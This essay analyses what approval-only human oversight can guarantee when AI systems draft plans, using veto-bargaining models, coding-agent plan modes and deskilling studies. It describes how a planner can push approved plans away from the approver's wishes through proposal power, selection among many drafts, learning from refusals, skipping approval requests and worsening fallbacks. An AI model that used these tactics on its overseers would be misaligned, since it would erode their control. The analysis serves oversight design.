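# What approval-only human oversight can guarantee when AI systems draft the options

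## The parts of an approval process: planner, approver and what follows a refusal

Approval-only oversight divides work between an AI system and whoever is responsible for the result. The system drafts a plan, and a person, a group or a second AI system accepts or refuses it. The overseer does not write any of the plan or set its terms beforehand. Software companies already sell coding tools that work roughly this way, and researchers have proposed related arrangements for much larger projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug. Lawmakers treat a human's power to refuse as a basic safeguard.

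An approval process begins when somebody states a goal. An AI system, the planner, drafts a plan to achieve it, and an approver accepts or refuses the plan. If the approver accepts, something carries out the plan, often the planner itself. If the approver refuses and accepts nothing else, the result is the reversion outcome, in which things go on as they would have without the plan.

Suppose a manager asks an AI system to arrange a business trip, and it returns one itinerary with a Tuesday flight, a hotel near the airport and three meetings. If she accepts, the system makes the bookings. If she refuses, nobody books anything. How bad that is depends on whether she has time to arrange the trip herself, whether fares are rising and whether the meetings can wait, none of which the itinerary mentions. Being able to refuse gives her much more power if refusing takes ten minutes of her time than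 if it means losing the trip. The system could also have returned a menu, which is a set of two or more plans from which she may pick one or none. A menu of three itineraries would give her more to choose from, but the system would still have drafted all three.

Economists who study organisations also distinguish between formal and real authority. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and it tends to go to whoever has the information. The manager has formal authority over her trip, but if the system has searched four hundred flights and she has seen one, much of the real authority may have moved to the system without any change in the rules. She may still hold it if she flies the route every week and can spot a bad connection unaided.

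The approver may be acting on someone else's behalf. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish the delegator, who sets the objective and has legitimate authority over it, from an operator who may grant approvals for the delegator. They distinguish both from the people who live with the consequences, who may have delegated nothing. They also separate the model from its harness, the software that mediates between the model's proposals and the environment, supplies its tools, handles its credentials and contains the approval gates. An approver therefore sees a plan only when and how the harness displays it. Zhu and Cai warn that the prompt can arrive after the decision that mattered. For example, a request to confirm payment for the airport hotel is of little use to a manager who would have objected to staying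 near the airport.

### Machines that draft, people who choose

Eric Drexler, writing from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argued in 2023 for separating the drafting of plans from the choice among them. He contrasted this design, which he called the open agency model, with the older picture of a unitary agent, a single AI system that holds goals, forms plans internally (possibly in secret) and acts on them. In an open agency, the goal is given as a prompt to several generative models, which return a range of plans. Independent critics help to compare the plans, and most are discarded. Other agents then carry out the selected plan in small steps, while monitors check the interim results and guide revisions. On oversight, Drexler argues that a plan in this arrangement has to exist outside the model, in a form that whatever executes it can interpret and that people, with some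 caveats, can also read. He adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

*Role Architectures*, Drexler's follow-up essay of the same year, is more explicit about the human role. It says that "choice is a human function", with AI systems helping to evaluate and explain the options. Drexler wanted the stakes of any single proposal to be low enough, and the steps small enough, that a system that only usually does what people intend could still be useful on ambitious tasks.

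The person in this design can do much more than veto plans. She supplies the prompt, which can include a budget or a rough plan, receives several plans along with criticism of them, and can change course as results come in. An organisation that keeps only the AI planner and the human signature cannot assume that Drexler's whole argument applies to it. The word "diverse" is also somewhat loose. Drexler describes roles, and he is clear that one capable model could fill all of them under different prompts. That makes the scheme cheap to run but leaves open how independent the critics would be of the drafters. Both essays argue from the structure of tasks and report no trials. Drexler observes that people often use AI this way already, for example to plan travel, which is easier to accept than his argument that the pattern scales.

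### How much the approver approves

An approver's signature can cover very different things. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives a five-level scale that helps to sort them. They define autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to run without involving its user, who may be a person or another AI system. They treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. They illustrate all five levels with the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

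| Level | User's role | Who settles the plan | What else the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans | Direct the whole workflow and call on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts and the user edits directly | Divide up the tasks, or take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent drafts, then redrafts on the user's comments | Pause the work and ask for changes to it |
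| 4 | Approver | The agent drafts and merely displays the plan | Supply credentials, resolve blockers, sign off on consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent drafts and revises as it goes | Read the logs and switch the agent off |

The level 4 label, "approver", can mislead because Feng and colleagues' approver does not approve the plan. The agent shows the plan for transparency and starts work, returning to the user only when it is stuck or reaches an action that needs consent. A user who can reject the plan is closer to level 3, but lacks that level's right to ask for changes.

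In their level 4 example, the agent settles on a casual, bullet-pointed document before compiling its report and asks the user to confirm. If the user says no, it offers other formats, but a user who finds the bullet points tolerable will say yes and never see the alternatives. A level 3 agent might have asked at the outset what the user needed from the report. The user can also decline to provide a key for an analysis tool, in which case the agent modifies the analysis to avoid the tool. The agent works out this reversion outcome after the refusal, so the user may have little idea what it will be when she refuses.

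Feng and colleagues acknowledge some of the difficulties. Users may stop paying attention and rubber-stamp requests, and a misaligned agent, whose objectives conflict with its user's, might exploit that to get risky actions through. The agent also has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need consent, because an approver cannot refuse an action that is never put to her. They are also wary of inferring much about safety from the level alone, reasoning that an agent that can start generating revenue for itself after one simple approval poses similar risks to an agent that needs no approval.

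### Consent to a plan and consent to an action

Action approval is consent to each single step while the work is under way. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues argue that some decisions, such as a large and irreversible payment, are too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. They imagine a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. A compulsory approval before the purchase would have given the user a chance to stop it. But they also note that the user needs enough context to understand what she is approving, and that the more approvals she has to give, the less time she can spend on each.

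Anthropic cites that second difficulty as its reason for offering plan approval, which is consent to a whole plan before work starts, in its coding agent Claude Code. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) explains that a task may need dozens of actions and that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. Plan Mode lets them review the intended course of action up front and still intervene later. The company adds that users tend to want to exercise judgment most over the overall strategy. This account is plausible enough, but it comes from the product's vendor and includes no figures.

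Claude Code offers both forms of consent and lets users combine them. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, the agent in Manual mode can read files freely but asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, it explores the code and writes a plan, and the software ordinarily blocks edits to the source until the user approves. The user's basic choices are then to accept the plan and review each edit individually, accept it and let the agent proceed in auto mode, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change.

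In auto mode, a separate AI model called the classifier usually approves individual actions. It checks them before they run and by default blocks actions such as production deployments and mass deletion of cloud storage. As of September 2026, auto mode was the built-in default for most terminal sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions, while Enterprise sessions started in Manual. Anthropic cautions that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations. A person who accepts a plan and chooses auto mode approves the strategy but leaves most later decisions to AI.

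Other vendors have built similar gates. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a plan mode that restricts the agent to read-only operations until it has produced a plan for the user to approve, whereas the default Agent mode begins implementing at once. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a version that lets the user approve a plan, request changes or quit, even when the user has set the agent to approve its other actions automatically. xAI discloses that this gate covers the agent's editing tools but not the command shell, which can also write to files. A user's refusal may therefore come after the agent has already changed something.

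Plan approval and action approval have different weaknesses. Rejecting a plan usually wastes little work because the main work hasn't begun, but the approver is judging a description that the work may not follow. An approver reviewing an action sees it in concrete form, sometimes as the exact command about to run, but earlier steps have already taken effect. If the approver refuses the thirtieth step, the results of the first twenty-nine remain. Checking every step is also not equivalent to checking the plan because, as Zhu and Cai point out, a sequence of individually permitted operations can add up to an outcome that nobody should have permitted.

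Most of these products let users do more than approve or refuse a plan. Users can also send it back with comments or, in Claude Code, rewrite it in a text editor. Strict approval-only oversight is therefore a limiting case, but it is also what happens in practice when users have no time to comment or edit.

Law and policy rely on human approval partly because it may do more than catch errors. Shavit and colleagues note that a person in the loop can also help to settle who is liable. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can override an output or stop the system. The high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). No person can approve every action in a long chain, so policy has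 moved towards human decisions at selected points, chosen by how risky an action is and how easily someone can reverse it.

The plan is an obvious candidate for one of those points, and the planner writes it. If the approver can only say yes or no, what can the approver guarantee, and what does the planner still decide?

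## What the power to refuse secures, and by whose judgment

An approver who can only accept or refuse can guarantee a result that she considers no worse than refusing, but she cannot guarantee anything better. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, derived this from a model of local referendums on public spending. An official proposes a budget to the voters, who either pass it or get the spending level that the law has already set. Nobody else may offer an alternative, so the voters cannot insist on the budget they would like best.

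In Romer and Rosenthal's model, an official seeks the largest budget that voters will approve. The official need not be acting in bad faith, since they had in mind people such as school superintendents, who may sincerely believe that their service deserves more money. The model assumes that the official knows the voters' preferences and makes a single proposal. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, list many other situations with the same structure. In one, a subordinate proposes an alternative to current policy, and a superior accepts or rejects the proposal. An AI planner under approval-only oversight is in much the same position as that subordinate.

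### A city's road budget

Cameron and McCarty use a simple version of the model in which each side dislikes a plan in proportion to its distance from that side's ideal. Suppose the approver's ideal is *a*, the reversion outcome *r* lies below it, and the planner's ideal *p* lies above it. The approver prefers any plan closer to *a* than *r* is, so her acceptance set runs from *r* to 2*a* − *r*. The planner submits the plan in that set closest to *p*, which is the smaller of *p* and 2*a* − *r*. At 2*a* − *r* the approver is indifferent between the plan and *r*, and the model assumes that she accepts.

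Suppose a city asks an AI planner to propose what share of its road budget goes to new roads, with the rest going to repairs. The approver wants 30 per cent. The planner's objective favours 60, perhaps because it rewards extra capacity and gives little weight to potholes. If the approver refuses, the share stays at 10. She would accept anything from 10 to 50, so the planner submits 50. This leaves her 20 points from her ideal, exactly as far as if she had refused. She would also have approved 30, but the planner's proposal power let it submit the acceptable share closest to 60.

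The planner will arrive at 50 without any scheming if it drafts many plans, discards those it predicts she would refuse, and submits the highest-scoring plan left on its objective. Small changes to the example give very different results, even though her right to refuse stays the same.

| Reversion outcome | Planner's ideal | Plan submitted | Distance from the approver's ideal of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
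| 10 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| 25 | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | 45 | 45 | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

Raising the reversion outcome from 10 to 25 lowers the plan from 50 to 35. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the same effect with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more the department can persuade voters to spend on the new one, even though a cost-benefit analysis would size the new bridge without considering the old one's value. Anything that makes refusal more painful, including a city's growing dependence on its planner, therefore pushes the plan further from what the approver wants.

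More approval rights therefore don't always give the approver more influence, a result Romer and Rosenthal derive for taxes. Suppose the city lets the planner put 25 per cent into new roads without asking anybody, and requires approval only for more. The reversion outcome is now 25, so the planner submits 35. The approver has given up part of her veto and got a plan much closer to her ideal, because her influence also depends on what happens when she refuses.

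If the planner's ideal is also 30, the approver loses nothing by letting it draft. If its ideal is 20, it submits 20, and she cannot get more because refusing would give her only 10. A veto can limit how far a planner goes but cannot make it go further. Cameron and McCarty describe a statistical study of American budgets by Kiewiet and McCubbins that supports a similar asymmetry. In that study, the president's veto gave him considerable power when he wanted to cut spending and much less when he wanted to raise it.

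In the model, the approver also never refuses, because the planner never submits anything she would turn down. Cameron and McCarty conclude that how often a veto is used does not indicate how powerful it is. In the road budget, the veto moved the plan from 60 to 50 without anybody using it. A city with a 100 per cent approval rate could not tell from that rate whether the threat of refusal had restrained the planner or the approver had stopped reading the plans.

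People do not always behave as the model predicts. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the division. Cameron and McCarty report that proposers typically offer more than theory predicts and that responders sometimes reject stingy offers. A human approver might likewise refuse 50 because she resents it. But Cameron and McCarty warn that the ultimatum game differs from even the simplest veto game, and they knew of little or no experimental work on veto games. It would therefore be unwise to count on resentment as a safeguard.

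### Whose preferences, and whose beliefs

Within the model, the guarantee does not depend on the planner's objective. A planner that favoured 90 or 100 per cent would still have to submit 50. This matters for AI systems because an approver may have no reliable way to inspect what a planner is optimising. She does not need to know, provided that she judges the plan and the reversion outcome correctly.

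The guarantee protects only the approver's preferences. A resident whose street is full of potholes might want just 15 per cent spent on new roads. A refusal would leave the share 5 points from his ideal, while the accepted plan puts it 35 points away. In Zhu and Cai's distinction, he is one of the people who live with the consequences without having delegated anything. If the approver cares about him, her own ideal will reflect that, but the veto itself does not protect him.

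The same problem can arise within a group of approvers. Suppose three council members decide by majority. They want shares of 20, 30 and 45 per cent, and would accept up to 30, 50 and 80 respectively. The planner needs two votes, so it still submits 50. The member who wanted 20 ends up 30 points from her ideal, whereas a refusal would have left her 10 points away. All three members would also prefer a share somewhat below 50. Similarly, in Romer and Rosenthal's bridge example, when the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a level of spending that every one of them would prefer to reduce.

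The guarantee also depends on the approver's beliefs, about both the plan and the reversion outcome. Let *V* be what the plan is really worth to her, by her own preferences, and *R* what the reversion outcome is really worth. Call her estimates *V′* and *R′*. Suppose she misjudges the plan by at most *e* and the reversion outcome by at most *d*. She accepts when *V′* is at least *R′*, and therefore:

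*V* ≥ *V′* − *e* ≥ *R′* − *e* ≥ *R* − *d* − *e*

A plan she accepts can be worse than the reversion outcome by at most *e* + *d*. By the same reasoning, she may refuse a plan that is better than that outcome by up to *e* + *d*.

In the road budget, suppose the planner's draft shows 50 per cent for new roads, but the true figure is 56 because the draft counts some road widening as repair. The approver also believes that refusing would leave the share at 10, when the rules would put it at 14. She thinks both outcomes are 20 points from her ideal of 30, and she accepts. The plan is really 26 points away, and the reversion outcome only 16. Her errors of 6 and 4 points add up, so the plan she accepts is 10 points further from her ideal than the result of refusing.

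Her beliefs about the reversion outcome deserve as much attention as her beliefs about the plan, but they may get less. The planner submits a document about the plan, but a bare approval process doesn't require one about what happens if she refuses. If she wrongly thinks refusing would close the roads department for a month, she will accept plans she would otherwise reject, even if she understands every line of them.

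### How selection uses up the margin

The planner chooses which plan the approver sees and may choose one that she misjudges badly, so a bound of *e* + *d* may offer little reassurance even if she rarely makes large errors.

Suppose a plan is 1 unit worse than the outcome of refusing it. The approver knows the value of that outcome exactly, but her estimate of the plan's value has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1 unit. She accepts the plan only if the error raises her estimate by at least 1 unit, which happens 16 per cent of the time.

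Suppose the planner drafts 20 such plans, each truly 1 unit worse than refusal, and submits the one that will look best to her. If her errors in judging the plans are independent, she refuses only when all 20 errors are below 1 unit, which has a probability of about 0.84^20, or roughly 3 per cent. The submitted plan therefore passes about 97 per cent of the time, even though she judges any single plan as well as before.

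| Plans drafted | Best-looking plan passes, if all are 1 unit worse than refusal | Best-looking plan passes, if all are 2 units worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 90% |

The winning plan, the best-looking of the 20, appears on average almost 0.9 units better than refusing, so it usually won't look like a borderline case either. If the approver checks her decisions by asking whether they felt close, she will find little to worry about.

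If the approver never misjudges a plan by more than *e*, the result cannot go beyond *e* + *d*, even if the plan is selected from a thousand drafts. However, selection moves the accepted plan towards that limit. Her typical error is a fair guide to how badly things may go with one draft, but with hundreds, her largest errors matter much more, and she probably knows less about those. An AI system can easily draft another hundred plans, whereas a human subordinate would be unlikely to prepare twenty.

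The 97 per cent figure depends on the planner being able to predict how each plan will look to the approver. If it cannot predict this, its choice is effectively random and the figure falls back to 16 per cent. If its forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with her actual errors, the plan it picks still passes about 47 per cent of the time. Such forecasts could come from a record of her past decisions or from another AI model that imitates her.

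The calculation also assumes that every draft is worse than refusal. If the planner's objective broadly matches the approver's, many of the 20 plans will be good, and the best-looking one will often be among them. Selection does most damage when the objective pushes the whole set towards plans that are bad for her. Treating the drafts as independent also favours the planner, since twenty variations on one idea may all mislead her or all fail to. On the other hand, the calculation takes the descriptions as given, and a planner that can slant them may need fewer drafts.

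If the approver accepts only plans that look better than refusal by a margin of at least *e* + *d*, she will never accept one that is actually worse, but she may turn down plans that are better than refusal by up to twice that amount. In the 20-plan example, requiring a margin of 1 unit cuts the chance of a bad plan passing from 97 to 37 per cent. It does not rule out bad plans entirely, because normally distributed errors have no upper limit.

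### Refusing in the hope of a better offer

Demanding a margin could help her even if she made no errors. An approver who was certain to refuse anything above 40 per cent for new roads would get 40, because the planner would rather have 40 than 10. But the planner has to believe that she would refuse. She would rather accept a final offer of 45 than end up with 10, and if the planner knows this, it has little reason to give way.

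Letting the planner submit another plan after a refusal does not solve the problem by itself. Cameron and McCarty report Primo's result that if both sides know each other's preferences, the planner makes the same offer in a repeated game as in a single round. The approver would accept 50 in the last round, so refusing in the round before gains her nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The result holds for almost any degree of patience on either side.

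The result changes if the planner is unsure what the approver wants. Suppose her ideal is either 20 or 30, and the reversion outcome is still 10. She will accept at most 30 if her ideal is 20, and up to 50 if it is 30. The planner can submit 30, which is certain to pass, or gamble on 50, which passes only if her ideal is 30. Cameron and McCarty's condition for the gamble implies that the planner submits 50 only if it puts the probability that her ideal is 20 below one half. Above that, it submits 30. An approver whose ideal is 30 then gets her ideal because the planner thought she was too likely to be stricter.

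She now has a reason to refuse even plans she prefers to the reversion outcome. Suppose she wants 30 and the planner opens with 45. She thinks a refusal is equally likely to end the process, leaving the share at 10, or to bring an offer of 30. Refusing would leave her 10 points from her ideal on average, while accepting would leave her 15 points away, so she should refuse. Cameron and McCarty call this a strategic veto. It works because the planner cannot tell whether she refused out of conviction or to get a better offer.

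*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) shows that refusing strategically may not favour the approver, even when redrafting takes little effort and the process can continue indefinitely. In its model, the proposer does not know the vetoer's ideal, may keep making offers and cannot commit to future ones. In one kind of equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone), though, the proposer starts with demanding offers and quickly makes concessions, which the paper calls skimming. If the vetoer's ideal might lie anywhere from the status quo to the proposer's own ideal, and both sides are patient, the vetoer then ends up with roughly what she wants.

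But there may also be an equilibrium in which the proposer does nearly as well as if it could commit itself in advance, by leapfrogging, which means starting with an offer close to the status quo. Their two-type example can be applied to the road budget. Suppose the approver's ideal share is either 30 or 40, refusal keeps the share at 10, and the planner's objective favours 60. The planner first offers a share just under 20. An approver who wants 30 accepts, because she expects that if she refuses, every later offer will be 60, which she would reject. An approver who wants 40 refuses, because 60 is slightly closer to her ideal than the first offer. Her refusal reveals that she wants 40, so the planner submits 60 and has no reason to come down. She accepts, since 60 is still better for her than 10.

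The approver who wants 40 therefore gets 60, because the planner learned what it needed from her refusal. The planner does better with this strategy than by submitting 50, which either approver would accept, when it puts the probability that she wants 40 above three in four.

Ali and colleagues prove their general result for patient players, under some technical conditions on preferences and on what the proposer believes about the vetoer. They also assume that accepted offers are final. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what each side expects of the other, which they call norms. Under some norms the proposer gains from being able to try again, while under others it may do worse than with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Allowing resubmission therefore does not by itself determine who benefits.

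Both extremes seem relevant to AI planners. When a system redrafts in seconds, little is lost by delay, which is what patience means in these models. But a system that keeps a record of an approver's decisions will presumably become more certain of her preferences, and as it does, the result approaches Romer and Rosenthal's 50 per cent.

Resubmission also gives the approver more chances to accept a bad plan by mistake. Suppose a planner submits 20 plans one after another, each truly 1 unit worse than refusal, and the approver judges each with a fresh, independent error of the kind described above. The chance that she accepts at least one is again 97 per cent. This time the planner does not have to predict how any plan will look to her, because she does the selecting herself. She can guard against this by becoming more demanding after each refusal or by limiting the number of attempts, but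 if she gets tired she may become less demanding.

### Actions that never reach the approver

The guarantee covers only what the planner submits, so if the planner chooses when to ask for approval, it also determines which actions humans can veto.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this choice. An already trained system proposes an action at each step. The AI agent chooses whether to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The human side can substitute another action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. If the agent plays, the proposed action goes ahead whatever the human has chosen. Overman and Bayati exclude an override to represent settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible.

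The paper then proves that, under certain conditions, if the agent is no worse off by switching from asking to playing at some step, the human is no worse off either. One condition is that the interaction forms a Markov potential game, which means that when either player alone changes strategy, a single shared function changes by the same amount as that player's own result. So if the agent is no worse off by playing, the shared function has not fallen. The human's result equals this function plus a term that depends only on the agent's strategy. The second condition, the ask-burden assumption, says that this term does not fall when the agent stops asking. Since neither part of the human's result falls, the human is no worse off.

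These conditions assume much of what an approver would want to establish. The simplest way to meet them is to give the agent and the human identical rewards, as Overman and Bayati do in their main experiments. They acknowledge that the guarantee is then straightforward, since whatever helps one helps the other. The ask-burden assumption also excludes a human who benefits directly from being asked more often, which could rule out an approver who learns about the work through the questions she receives.

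A weaker version of their result allows the agent's and the human's interests to differ. Suppose the value of any joint strategy to the agent is always within *k* of its value to the human. If the agent prefers playing to asking by more than 2*k*, the human prefers it too. If the agent's preference is smaller, playing may leave the human worse off than asking would, by up to 2*k*. The arithmetic is almost the same as for the approver's errors, where she compared a plan with a refusal and could misjudge each. Here the agent makes the comparison, and its valuations of playing and asking may each differ from the human's by up to *k*. The human's protection therefore depends on how closely the agent's objective matches her interests.

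Overman and Bayati tested the arrangement in two settings. The first was a small grid world in which the system had learned an efficient route before lava was added along it. The system learned when to ask and the simulated human learned when to oversee, and violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero. The simulated human did not know the best route and, when it intervened, picked a safe action at random. This suggests that an overseer can be useful even if it knows much less about the task than the system does, provided it can recognise danger.

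The second test used 144 scenarios in which an AI agent works with tools such as email, payment services and smart locks. In one of them, a user asks it to place a first trade without saying how much or whether to buy or sell. One language model played the agent and another played the human, each with about 30 billion parameters. After training, the agent asked at 99.4 per cent of risky steps and only 3.9 per cent of safe ones. The model playing the human oversaw 99.8 per cent of risky steps and 2.7 per cent of safe ones.

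These rates are impressive, but they come from two models trained together on the same reward, in scenarios where the researchers had already marked the risky steps and set the penalties. Overman and Bayati leave trials with human overseers to future work. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to ask if not asking lowers its own reward. An agent whose reward ignored the harm would have no such reason to ask, and if it didn't ask, the human could not stop it under the rules of the game.

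## How the fallback worsens as people come to depend on AI-drafted plans

In the road budget, refusal left 10 per cent of the money for new roads and the planner submitted 50. Suppose that a few years later nobody at the city can award a construction contract without the planner's help, so refusal would leave nothing for new roads. The approver, whose ideal is still 30, will now accept the planner's ideal of 60, which is 30 points from her own instead of 20. Her veto still guarantees her an outcome no worse than refusal, but that guarantee protects her less because refusal is now worse for her.

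The fallback can also worsen while the share stays the same. If the approver refuses, the city's own staff might still put 10 per cent into new roads but choose poor sites for them. Let *L* be how bad refusal is for her, measured in percentage points from her ideal share of 30. She will accept any share within *L* points of 30, so the planner submits 30 + *L*, up to its favourite share of 60. Once *L* passes 30, a worse fallback no longer changes the plan, but it leaves her worse off if the planner breaks down. At an *L* of 45, an outage would hurt her more than the planner's favourite plan, which is only 30 points from her ideal.

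If the planner shares her aims, a worsening fallback may not affect the plans it submits. If its ideal is also 30, it submits 30 however bad the fallback gets. The city could dismiss its budget analysts to save their salaries and see no change in its plans. But if the supplier later installs a model whose objective favours 60, the plan rises to 60, whereas the old fallback would have limited it to 50. A city that monitors only the quality of its plans would have no warning of this change.

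### What wears the fallback down

The people who would have to draft a new plan after a refusal may have lost the skill. A city could test this by asking them to draft one without AI, having outside experts grade it blind, and comparing the time and quality with what the same people managed before. Their work with AI is a poor guide to how well they can draft without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help did worse when they later worked alone. Their assisted results were higher than their later solo results by an average of 0.22 correct items a minute. An approver who judges her staff's ability to draft a replacement by what they produce with AI may overestimate it and refuse a plan she should have accepted.

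Skilled people may also leave, and the software they used may go with them. A head count would miss other problems, such as a data format that only the planner can read. The city would learn more from a drill in which it switches the planner off and counts the days until somebody produces an acceptable plan. It also needs to know who will replace today's experts. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about working with its model Claude. Some reported fewer chances to mentor colleagues, who now took their questions to Claude first. These are self-reports from one unusual company, but they describe a loss that wouldn't appear in staffing figures for years.

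A deadline can leave too little time to use a fallback that the rules allow. Suppose the council must pass its budget by 30 June and its staff need six weeks to draft one. If the planner submits its draft on 1 May, the council can refuse it and staff still have time to write their own. If the planner submits on 20 June, the fallback is whatever the rules impose when a budget fails. The measure to track is the days left at submission minus the days staff need to redraft. Staff will need more days as their drafting skill fades, so even a 1 May submission may eventually come too late.

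Plans already under way create a different problem. Suppose a bypass is worth 100 million to the city and the accepted plan costs 80 million. After the city has spent 40 million, the planner reports that finishing will take another 85 million instead of the planned 40. A half-built bypass is worth nothing, and making the site safe would cost 5 million. Finishing now gains the city 15 million and stopping loses it 5 million, so the approver should accept, as she should for any figure up to 105 million. The city then pays 125 million for a road worth 100 million, although both of her decisions were sensible at the time. To anticipate this, she needs an estimate of the cost of stopping at each stage, preferably before work starts and from somebody other than the planner.

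### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Researchers have studied lost skill more closely than the other routes, and the best-known field evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps in late 2021. The date of each examination then determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived with unaided ones in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre.

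The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. With the AI, the rate was 25.3 per cent, which was better than the unaided rate in the same months but no better than the earlier unaided rate. If the fall is real, the AI looked useful partly because unaided detection had got worse.

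There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the fall. Nobody randomised patients between the two periods, and the later patients were slightly younger. In a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so workload might explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to a suspension of Poland's screening programme, which freed capacity for other patients. They accept that the increase may have distorted the comparison. They had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they cannot show whether busier doctors hurried.

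Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, add that two secondary measures did not decline significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. One of these measures is weak evidence against such a loss, because the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The other, the number of advanced adenomas, barely changed.

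A Norwegian trial has since found no such effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent, though after adjustment for differences between the doctors, the rate in the last phase was almost the same as in the first.

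This trial wasn't randomised either, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a drop of up to 24 per cent in the odds of finding a polyp. So a modest loss of skill is still possible, but the Polish result no longer looks typical of what happens after a few months of AI use.

Research on pilots may be a closer guide than research on colonoscopists, who mostly have to notice things, because an approver who refuses a plan has to work out what to do instead. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Casner and others in which automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. They also cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' skills. But pupils with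 a calculator still have to set up the problem themselves, unlike an approver who receives finished plans.

### Skills that never form

A future approver may never have learned to do the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI chat assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library new to all of them. They then took a quiz without AI on reading code, finding errors and understanding the library's concepts.

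The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred trials if AI had no effect. Shen and Tamkin call it 17 per cent, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15. The AI group was not significantly faster, though all of its members finished the second task and four of the 26 people without AI did not. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors, which is a problem for oversight because approvers have to find errors. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors, a median of three against one, and fixed them.

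Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who left all the coding to it finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 per cent. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent, close to the average without AI. But participants chose these approaches themselves, so the better scorers may have been more curious or more able.

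The experiment lasted about an hour, covered one library and tested people immediately afterward, so it cannot show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month on the job. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do more of the work to cause larger losses. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Other similarly short experiments had similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading task with 168 participants. Once the researchers removed the AI, people who had used it solved 76 per cent of the problems, compared with 89 per cent for the control group, and skipped more of them. The way the AI is designed can reduce the harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Unrestricted AI help lowered pupils' later unaided scores,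 but a tutor that guided them through the work largely avoided this.

None of this shows that organisations are already losing the ability to plan for themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that nobody is in a good position to tell. Controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale, while data on AI use covers millions of people but mostly shows them using skills they already have.

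### When today's plan becomes tomorrow's default

Many plans stay in force until another replaces them, so accepting one also sets the fallback for the next decision. This need not hurt the approver if there is only one. Suppose she accepts 50 per cent for new roads, which becomes the default. The planner's target is still 60, but she refuses because she prefers 50 to anything higher. If a new model has a target of 0, the lowest share she will accept is 10. Each plan she accepts is at least as good for her as the one it replaces, so a series of acceptances cannot leave her worse off than when she started. She could also have stayed at the original 10 by refusing every plan.

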